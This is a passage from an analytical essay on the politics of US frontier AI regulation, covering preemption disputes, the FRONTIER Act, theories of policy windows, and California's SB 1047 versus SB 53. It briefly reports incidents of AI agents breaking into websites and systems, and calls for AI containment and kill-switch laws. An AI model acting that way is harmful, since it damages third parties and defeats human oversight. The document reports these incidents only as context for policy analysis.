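Other beneficiaries have been less supportive of the network's positions. It spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. McAdams, one of its top beneficiaries, now wants "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support, wants federal legislation to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness". This is closer to what the donors wanted, but he may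 have held that view without their support.

Leading the Future doesn't need all of them to agree with it, because a few grateful, well-placed members could help to block or dilute a bill. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which favours stricter campaign finance rules, told Scripps News that the spending was "absolutely working" and would bring results in the new Congress. He may be right, but Congress passed no frontier AI law in 2026, so there is no final text to check for the donors' influence. The best-documented case of someone outside government affecting a federal AI rule that year is still Sacks's call to Trump about the executive order.

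## Why do supporters of AI regulation fail to agree on a bill?

People who favour regulating frontier AI disagree about whether Congress should override state AI laws, as do Leading the Future and Public First. Consumer groups and Republican governors both opposed a ban on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it in July 2025. Since then, the ban's opponents have not united behind any federal law.

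### Shared beliefs, or just a shared interest?

The political scientist Paul Sabatier argued in 1988 that shared beliefs hold coalitions together. In his advocacy coalition framework, the legislators, officials, campaigners and researchers who work on an issue form a few rival camps that last for years. He ranked beliefs by how firmly camp members hold them. Deep core beliefs are basic values, such as how much freedom to give up for safety. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one issue, including how serious the problem is and which level of government should deal with it. Secondary beliefs concern details like deadlines and budgets. Members bargain readily over these details but rarely give up a policy core belief.

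The economist Bruce Yandle described a looser kind of alliance in 1983, using the example of some American states that banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because legal shops had to close. The two groups didn't need to share any beliefs, or even to meet. But the bootleggers cared about the form of the law, since a ban that stopped people drinking on Sundays would have ruined them.

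The two theories differ on whether federal preemption of state law would help a bill keep its supporters. Sabatier classes beliefs about how to divide power between levels of government as policy core beliefs, so his theory predicts that preemption would split the supporters of regulation. But a single national standard is the main thing companies could gain from a frontier AI law, so a bill without preemption may lose the companies that support it out of self-interest, which Yandle calls "bootleggers".

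### What each group wants

Groups worried about catastrophic risk generally want compulsory testing or audits of the largest developers, but they disagree about what to concede in return. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president Brad Carson also helps run Public First, said a national framework needed "mandatory testing" and that voluntary commitments could not replace state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was willing to accept some preemption of state laws. He called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of comments published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

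Unions and civil liberties groups would lose more from preemption, because state laws also cover harms that workers and consumers already face. The presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions gave the sponsors' first draft a "hard no" and called it "a giveaway to the AI industry", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Parents' and child-protection groups also opposed the ban on state laws. Their main concern is chatbots, and an audit for catastrophic risk would do little to stop a chatbot from harming a teenager.

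Populist conservatives dislike both federal interference and the technology companies. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told The Dispatch in 2025 that AI could bring "massive and potentially severely dislocating change" to the economy. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter".

The industry is divided too. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have backed outside assessment. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and third-party audits. But the investors behind Leading the Future want lighter rules. Trade groups mostly want a single set of rules but differ on how much regulation to accept in return.

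### Ninety-nine votes against the moratorium

In May 2025, the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Jay Obernolte later called the clause a "messaging amendment" and said he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she would have voted against the bill if she had known the clause was in it.

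Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium, and 40 attorneys general from both parties also opposed it. On 1 July, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote, and the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill. The bill needed only a simple majority to pass, so opponents could not rely on a filibuster and needed a majority to remove the moratorium.

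The 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium makes the Senate look more united than it was. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, so its main champion, Ted Cruz, must have voted to remove it. Cruz told reporters that month that it would "absolutely" come back. Some of the other 98 may also have voted to remove it only because they saw that they couldn't save it.

In November, Trump and House Republican leaders tried to attach a similar ban to the defence bill, but this attempt also failed. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, had told them to create national protections "as a regulatory floor" instead (Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025)).

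### The White House tries without Congress

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws would become ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

Alan Butler, executive director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued within days that a president cannot repeal a state law. By May 2026, the task force existed but the Commerce review had stalled, according to the National Law Review.

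The administration could still put pressure on states. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one that, according to EPIC, dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had sued over the old law, though no court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)).

In Utah, the White House opposed a bill from a fellow Republican, state representative Doug Fiefia, proposing safety plans and incident reports for frontier developers. In February, it wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia unseated a Republican state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Sponsoring the bill evidently did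 not prevent him from winning, though his win doesn't show that Republican voters wanted the bill.

On 20 March, the White House published a four-page framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It did not itself preempt any laws. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, said the framework underscored the urgency of American leadership in AI. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

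### What the June draft offered

Obernolte and Lori Trahan then proposed a compromise. Their discussion draft of 4 June 2026 would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while letting them regulate how people deploy and use those models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check them every six months. These duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)).

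Trahan defended the deal in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard," she said. She had opened her negotiations with Obernolte on other subjects and thought the three-year limit would force Congress to return to the issue. Many of her usual allies opposed preemption on principle, but judging by this interview, she would accept it on the right terms.

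The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the draft. Mollenkamp reports in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that NetChoice, another trade group, was generally supportive but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". Carson called preemption of state laws a "generational mistake", and ARI had already begun advertising in Massachusetts to urge Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Public Citizen, the union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Knowledge also objected. A letter from 203 state legislators in 42 states warned that technology companies would use the preemption clause in court to attack other state laws.

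Some of Trahan's fellow Democrats also opposed the draft. Ted Lieu and two other co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission rejected it the day it came out, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy (2026)). Meanwhile, the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

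### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the safety rules and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report when deploying it and report serious safety incidents.
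- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment.

The Commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding.

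The new preemption clause was much narrower. It covered only risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and it preserved privacy law, consumer law and laws that protect minors.

The narrower clause won over Public Knowledge by addressing its main concern, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. People from nine organisations praised the bill in the comments Trahan's office collected, though several wanted changes. AVERI, an AI evaluation institute, asked for state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

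ARI was still unhappy with the bill. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson complained that preemption would start at once, while the market for private auditors would take years to develop. That may be too pessimistic, since the bill gives officials 180 days to write the licensing rules, but preemption would probably still start before auditors were ready. The sponsors had narrowed the restriction on states, but they made it permanent by dropping the draft's three-year limit. They also dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers.

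Some critics doubted that the federal side of the bargain would work. The draft had authorised $100 million a year for the government's existing AI testing centre. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicted that the new under secretary in charge would have an "unprepared, underpowered office".

The rewrite won more support outside Congress than inside it. The six House members who introduced the bill, listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), were the same six who released the June draft. By November, only six more members had joined them, bringing the total to one sponsor and 11 co-sponsors.

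The narrower clause was also worth less to companies. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, while Trahan's summary names three state statutes as examples of laws the clause would displace. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Even if his assumptions are right, a clause this narrow would capture only part of that saving. CCIA was not among the organisations quoted in praise of the bill. TechNet, another trade group, called the June proposal "a constructive starting point" and welcomed the new bill as part of a continuing conversation, which falls short of an endorsement.

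### Trahan's floor and Obernolte's ceiling

On 19 November, after the Democrats won the House, Trahan published an outline that replaced the clause with floor preemption, which would allow stricter state laws to remain in force. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to help build new models with little human involvement.

Suppose federal law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while one state allows 15 days and another only 24 hours. If the federal law is a ceiling, the deadline is 72 hours everywhere. If it is a floor, it displaces the 15-day rule but the 24-hour rule survives. A company that reports within 72 hours would have met the 15-day deadline anyway, so a floor does little to reduce its compliance burden.

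Obernolte had not backed the change by 1 December. He and Trahan had argued for a single federal framework in a joint Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. When they introduced the bill in July, Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A federal floor breaks that promise because it lets states set stricter rules. The election may explain why Trahan changed her position, since she will no longer need Republican votes in the House, although she will still need some in the Senate.

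| Proposal | Effect on state law | Support it gained | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | No state AI regulation for ten years | Trump, Cruz | Governors, attorneys general, consumer groups, populist Republicans |
| Draft, June 2026 | No state laws on model development for three years | Two software trade groups | ARI, unions, Public Knowledge, Democratic commission co-chairs |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties in three areas, permanently | Public Knowledge, several safety groups | ARI |
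| Outline, November 2026 | Stricter state laws survive | Grants Public Citizen's 2025 request for a floor | Obernolte has not joined |

A deal is still conceivable. At a panel on 1 December, Butler said Congress should match the strongest state protections and that a strong enough federal law could provide a common standard. Schruers, on the same panel, said preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that he wanted a harmonised national approach (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

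If Congress copied the strictest state rules, a federal floor and a federal ceiling would have the same effect on the day the law passed. They would differ only when a state later wanted to go further. Much of the dispute is about whether states should be able to do that, because AI changes quickly and Congress rarely updates its laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told the panel. Supporters of preemption also want Congress to act soon. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", as states keep passing different laws (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026)).

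Even if federal law only sets a minimum standard that states can exceed, someone has to decide which law is stricter. A state might require more frequent audits than Congress but apply them to fewer companies. Trahan had not published the full text by late November, and developers would have good reason to take such cases to court (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

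### Why blocking is easier than enacting

The moratorium's opponents had to agree only that it was worse than existing law. Hawley could object out of fear for jobs, the governors to keep their powers, and Public Citizen to protect consumers, without having to decide together who should audit OpenAI.

Each new objection to a bill can cost it supporters and add them to the coalition blocking it. Suppose 80 senators want some law on frontier AI, but the bill contains five disputed clauses, and each clause costs it the votes of a different eight senators. Only 40 are left, 20 short of the 60 needed to end debate. A skilled sponsor can win some of them back by amending the bill, but the changes may drive others away, as Trahan found.

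Supporters agree more easily on a bill that leaves out the disputed parts. In April 2026, Obernolte and Lieu introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combined more than 20 earlier proposals on subjects such as research and standards. It left preemption and the scope of any compulsory duties unresolved. ARI called it "thoughtful". Six weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft that included preemption and compulsory audits, and Lieu and ARI both opposed it.

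Both theories explain part of this. Yandle's explains why the 2025 moratorium was so weak, since companies would have gained a great deal but hardly any moral campaigners supported it. It fits the FRONTIER Act less well. The bill's commercial supporters were lukewarm even before Trahan proposed a floor, so she may have given up less industry support than the theory suggests. Sabatier's framework fits the dispute over state power well, but it is harder to square with Public Knowledge's shift, within weeks, from opposing a preemption clause to backing a narrower one. Perhaps the group only ever objected to the clause's breadth, which is a secondary belief. The framework is also meant for coalitions that have existed for a decade or more, and most of the groups fighting over frontier AI are newer than that.

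Disagreement among supporters also does not fully explain what happened to the FRONTIER Act. The coalition behind it was broader in July than in June, and no committee had rejected it. In mid-September, Obernolte told Saxena that the pieces of the original draft could be recombined in time for a floor vote in December. By then, the FRONTIER Act had been waiting in committee for eight weeks, under a chairman from his own party.

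## When do crises lead to AI laws?

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had already drafted the safety rules that became the FRONTIER Act when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. The bill stayed in committee, even though the timing seemed good. According to Solender, the two parties in Congress now cooperate most often in response to crises, as when they passed infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. These examples may slightly overstate the role of crises, since it is hard to see the infrastructure law as a response to the attack.

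### Three theories of sudden change

John Kingdon wrote *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three streams that run through government largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a situation as something they should fix, perhaps because a statistic worsens or a disaster happens. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, sometimes years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and the public mood. A reform window opens when someone can join all three, and it usually closes quickly.

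Kingdon mostly wanted to explain how an issue gets onto the agenda, which is easier than getting a law passed. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes how later scholars divided his policy window in two. In an agenda window, a problem is matched with a solution to produce a proposal. In a decision window, the proposal's supporters have to find the votes, so party numbers and vetoes matter. In Øvald's revision of this model, the agenda window produces only a commitment, as has often happened with frontier AI, and politicians bargain over the contents afterwards.

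Kingdon called the disasters that can open policy windows "focusing events", but he used the term for anything from a plane crash to a politician's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland limited it to sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest future harm, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most such events change which issues dominate an area of policy, and that interest groups often try to expand the issue or contain it, but a law does not always follow. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, add that a single event seldom opens a window, because experience with the problem usually has to accumulate first.

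Under Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, a small circle of officials and interests often controls both how people understand an issue and which institutions deal with it. As a result, policy changes little until outsiders get the issue in front of a new committee, court or level of government, and then a lot may change at once. One of their examples is American nuclear power, which a single agency and a single congressional committee dominated until the 1970s, when several committees and a new, more sceptical regulator took over.

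| Theory | When major change comes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdon | A recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide | A major law passes without one of them |
| Birkland | Groups exploit a sudden event, often after several similar ones | A major event leaves attention and lobbying unchanged |
| Baumgartner and Jones | New institutions take up the issue and the old understanding of it breaks down | Policy changes steadily, in small steps |

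### Schumer's forums, 2023–2024

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made Congress pay attention to AI, although it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it was a product launch that harmed no identifiable group. In June 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said that committee hearings alone would not be enough and that Congress had to "invent a new process" (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*). He promised a series of AI Insight Forums with outside experts. MeriTalk reported that he expected the plan to lead to federal AI policy within "months".

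More than 150 experts took part in nine forums that autumn (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*). On 15 May 2024, almost eleven months after the speech, Schumer and three other senators published a 31-page roadmap of recommendations, leaving others to write the bills. The senators asked for at least $32 billion for civilian AI innovation, but The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* described the document as "light on calls for specific regulations".

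When Schumer's AI roadmap came out, the presidential election was less than six months away. According to Axios, there was little time to settle what the roadmap had left open, and the consultancy ML Strategies thought a comprehensive AI law unlikely in that Congress. Before seeing the document, Ted Cruz said he was "very confident it will be aimed in the wrong direction". House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted to avoid what he regarded as European overregulation. Schumer hoped to put some AI provisions into the annual defence bill, but no frontier AI law resulted. In November, the Republicans won the Senate and the White House.

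Both parties recognised the problem and Schumer had a friendly majority in the Senate, but he started looking for a proposal only after the policy window had opened, which is late by Kingdon's account. A finished bill might well have failed in Johnson's House anyway, so the forums may only have kept Congress from finding out whether one could pass. Biden didn't need a committee's approval, and he signed his executive order in October 2023 while the forums were still going on.

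Leicht argues nearly the opposite, that supporters of safety rules moved too early. They asked politicians to regulate dangers that had mostly not appeared yet, so the rules would impose immediate burdens in return for hypothetical benefits. Some of their warnings, notably about AI-designed pathogens, left officials more alarmed than the evidence at the time justified, which hurt the supporters' credibility. He thought they might have done better to build up institutions and delay the fight over binding rules until they could point to more tangible risks, as they could two years later.

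### From Mythos to the midterms

| 2026 | Event | What the US government did next |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos | The White House drafted a system of reviews, and Trump signed a weaker voluntary version on 2 June |
| July | OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach | House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in November |
| September | People at Anthropic and OpenAI warned about their own products | Senate talks stalled, the House left for six weeks, and six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump |
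| November | Democrats won both chambers | Trump signed a law on permits and data-centre electricity, and Democrats prepared AI bills for January |

Mythos mainly prompted action from the White House, where one signature was enough. The Hugging Face breach fits Birkland's definition better, and members of Congress used it much as he would expect. In *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported on 24 August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add language on containing AI systems. The committee did not take up the bill.

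In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risks from the companies' own models. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal then pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their bill for a federal evaluation programme. In a letter quoted by Solender, they wrote that recent incidents of AI agents breaking into websites and systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do. DeLeo and colleagues would expect a policy window to open through a series of incidents like this.

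Unlike in 2023, there were plenty of drafts. Crowell & Moring describe about a dozen bills and frameworks on frontier safety and AI-enabled hacking. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would have a federal standards agency write rules for using agents securely. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new regulator existed. In October, a bipartisan group of senators proposed a narrower bill, which would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

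Advocates usually respond to a focusing event by attaching remedies they already favoured to it, and most of those remedies fail. DeLeo and colleagues note that on very divisive issues, some groups deliberately flood the debate to deny their rivals space on the agenda. There is no evidence that anyone did so here, but a dozen remedies still competed for attention in the same few weeks.

John Kennedy told Everett and Gold in mid-September that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks afterward. On 28 September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) found only one measure Congress could plausibly take up before the election, a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

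The calendar gets too much of the blame for Congress's failure to act. If the House had stayed in Washington through October, Johnson would still have been Speaker, and Trump could still have vetoed whatever it passed. In July, a window opened for putting AI regulation on the agenda, but not for enacting it, so it is a little misleading to say that Congress let the window close.

### Electricity and chips

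Congress did act on other AI issues that autumn. The permitting bill that the Senate had advanced on 9 November became law on 3 December, less than three months after its sponsors introduced it. According to *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026), regulators will have to require new data centres either to plan how to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own supply. Trump also wanted the rest of the bill, which speeds up approval of energy projects and limits lawsuits against them.

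In a study that Signé cites, Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media influenced what policymakers discussed when the subject was economic, but not when it was ethical. Voters had just approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, and household electricity bills are an economic issue. The law fits Schiff's finding, but a single law is weak evidence for it.

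The Nvidia scandal led to action even faster. Lau and colleagues date the first newspaper report about Jensen Huang and the suspected Chinese agent to 29 October. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. By 3 December, 35 days after the first report, the sponsors of three chip bills had the approvals needed to add those bills to the defence bill, according to Eastland.

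The chip bills were already written, so the scandal mostly gave their sponsors a better argument. The FRONTIER Act was also written, but Johnson opposed new duties on AI developers. Kingdon's politics stream can explain this difference, but here it adds little to the veto-player explanation.

### Terrorism, oil spills and school shootings

Older cases show how much the time between a disaster and a law can vary.

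| Event | Law | Time | Was a draft ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | USA Patriot Act, October 2001 | Six weeks | Largely |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 months | Congress had long been deadlocked over the subject |
| Columbine school shooting, April 1999 | No major gun safety law until June 2022 | 23 years | Many proposals, no agreement |

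*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) points out that many, if not most, provisions of the Patriot Act had been on conservatives' wish list for years. Congress passed the act in 2001, but the official commission on the September 11 attacks began work more than a year after them and reported in 2004. A frontier AI law passed within weeks of a disaster would probably also come from an existing draft, whether or not that draft addressed what had gone wrong.

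After the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, television showed birds and sea mammals covered in oil. Environmental groups testified in Congress more often after the spill and mentioned it by name. Oil companies testified less often and preferred to talk about spills in general. Birkland described such efforts to expand and contain an issue in 1998, and in this case the groups trying to expand it won.

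After Columbine, people blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and underfunded schools. Congress settled for harsher penalties and money for school security, which it could pass fairly easily. DeLeo and colleagues wrote in 2021 that school shootings capture attention but do not often lead to policy change. In 2022, a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed what Solender calls the first major gun safety law in decades. Repeated shootings may have worn down the opposition, as the accumulation argument implies, or a few senators may have found a compromise that nobody had tried.

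The Hugging Face breach resembles a fourth case, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. That accident did no visible damage, and the nuclear industry argued to Congress that its layers of safety equipment had worked. Supporters of AI regulation also had no pictures of visible harm, like those of oiled birds after an oil spill. Hawley called the incidents proof of danger at about the same time that Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

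All these cases are famous, so we can't use them to estimate how often disasters produce laws. We would need a list that also included the disasters most people have forgotten.

### Can anyone spot a window in advance?

Birkland admits that his theory is "entirely retrodictive", meaning that we can tell how much an event mattered only from what happens afterwards. Much writing about policy windows is retrodictive too, since commentators say a window was open if a law passes and closed if it fails. Blaming every failure on a lack of political will has the same flaw, because it also infers the cause from the outcome.

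In hindsight, people can also credit a crisis with changes that were already under way. Baumgartner and Jones found that the old alliance behind nuclear power had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many Americans believe ended nuclear power's expansion.

Occasionally someone identifies a window beforehand. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) said there was "currently a window" for evidence-based policy and that it might not stay open. California enacted SB 53 three months later. A forecast is better evidence than hindsight, but this one gave no closing date and could hardly have been wrong. Governor Newsom had also commissioned the report, which was some reason to expect him to act. Kennedy's prediction in September was more precise and had held up by early December, although predictions that a bill will fail in Congress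 are usually right.

A more promising approach is to check each stream separately before any vote. Signé describes measures by Cairney and Zahariadis that cover, for example, whether a proposal is technically feasible and affordable, whether the governing party is associated with the issue, and whether organised opposition is limited. In September 2026 organised opposition was plainly not limited, and an observer could have known that without waiting to see which bills failed.

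### What would count as a missed window in 2027

Democrats will start the new Congress with many bills, but the president may veto them. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, reports that Sanders told NPR Trump might still be persuadable on AI safety because "he changes his mind every day". Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that the threat of a veto will stop the more aggressive proposals and leave room for a narrow law. It mentions a discussion draft from Anthropic that defines a catastrophic risk as one that materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage.

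To avoid judging by hindsight, it helps to set the test now. A window will have opened if all of these conditions hold at the same time for at least two months of 2027:

- Leaders of both parties have responded to an incident, or to some other evidence of danger, by asking for a law and not just for better behaviour by companies.
- A bill with a full text has cleared a committee, and at least four Republican senators support that text.
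- Trump has not ruled out signing the bill, or its sponsors have attached it to a larger bill that he wants.

If that happens and no frontier AI law passes by the end of the year, Congress will have missed the window. Two months is an arbitrary figure, but choosing it beforehand prevents anyone from picking a convenient one later. The test does not require 60 declared votes in the Senate, because a bill with that much support would probably pass, and almost nothing would then count as a missed window.

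Failing the test would also help explain why legislation stalls. If Trump rules out every bill from the start, his veto is the better explanation. If disagreement over preemption keeps Democrats from finding four Republicans to support any single bill, the main problem is building a coalition. If no bill clears a committee even though Democrats run them, they will have a hard time blaming anyone else.

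Birkland has looked for an event's effects over the following two years, and for the July 2026 breach that period ends in July 2028. A law that took as long to pass as the Oil Pollution Act did after the Exxon Valdez spill would pass in December 2027, so summer 2027 will be too early to conclude that the breach won't lead to a law.

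## Why did some US states legislate when the UK did not?

If vetoes keep Congress from regulating frontier AI, Britain should have been able to do so easily. In July 2024, the Labour Party won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons on a manifesto that promised to regulate the most powerful models. The House of Lords can delay an ordinary bill for about a year but cannot stop it, and by convention it does not vote down a bill that carries out a manifesto promise.

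California legislated on frontier AI with SB 53, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill.

Comparing the UK with all the states slightly favours the states, because there are 50 of them. If each had a 5% chance of passing a frontier AI law, and they acted independently, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeded. California alone is a fairer comparison, because anyone choosing in advance where to regulate frontier AI would have picked it. According to Governor Gavin Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are there.

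The three states were also much less divided than Congress, since Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in each. In Michigan, where the parties split control of the legislature, a bill requiring outside evaluation was not close to approval in June 2026, according to CSIS. But one-party control was not enough, as Democratic Massachusetts had not passed its bill either, and Utah's died in a Republican Senate after the White House objected.

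### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

California offers the best evidence because Governor Newsom vetoed one of state senator Scott Wiener's frontier AI bills on 29 September 2024 and signed another exactly a year later, with the same party in control.

Newsom gave three main reasons for the veto. SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". It also ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Finally, he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He still said there was a problem to solve, and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

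Newsom didn't mention lobbying, but the Los Angeles Times reported the veto under the headline *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement published by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

The first two reasons do little to explain why he signed SB 53. The new law uses the same computing threshold as the old bill and reserves its heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company with a dangerous model has even fewer duties than under the old bill. It also ignores how people use a model. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts the law's focus on development with Colorado's approach, which covered high-risk uses. SB 53 partly addresses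 the first objection by requiring the state's technology department to recommend updated definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### The two bills compared

The table compares the version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that it sent to Newsom with the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which he signed into law.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
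|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10²⁶ training operations |
| Testing | Assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm, and keep records that let others repeat the tests | Large developers publish how they assess risk and summarise the results |
| Release | Ban if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
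| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down before training starts | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty |
| Transparency | Publish redacted safety plan and audit report | Large developers publish a safety framework; every frontier developer publishes a report on each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
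| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care; attorney general can seek damages | No general duty of care; attorney general can seek civil penalties |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train, and up to $300 million for a later one. Those penalties would have applied only when a violation caused harm or theft, or put public safety at imminent risk. SB 53 allows fines for a missing document, but the maximum of $1 million is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that can be fined. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must also publish reports, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

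SB 1047 would also have regulated businesses that rent out large computing clusters. They would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the bill's thresholds. SB 53 includes neither the rules for computing clusters nor the board.

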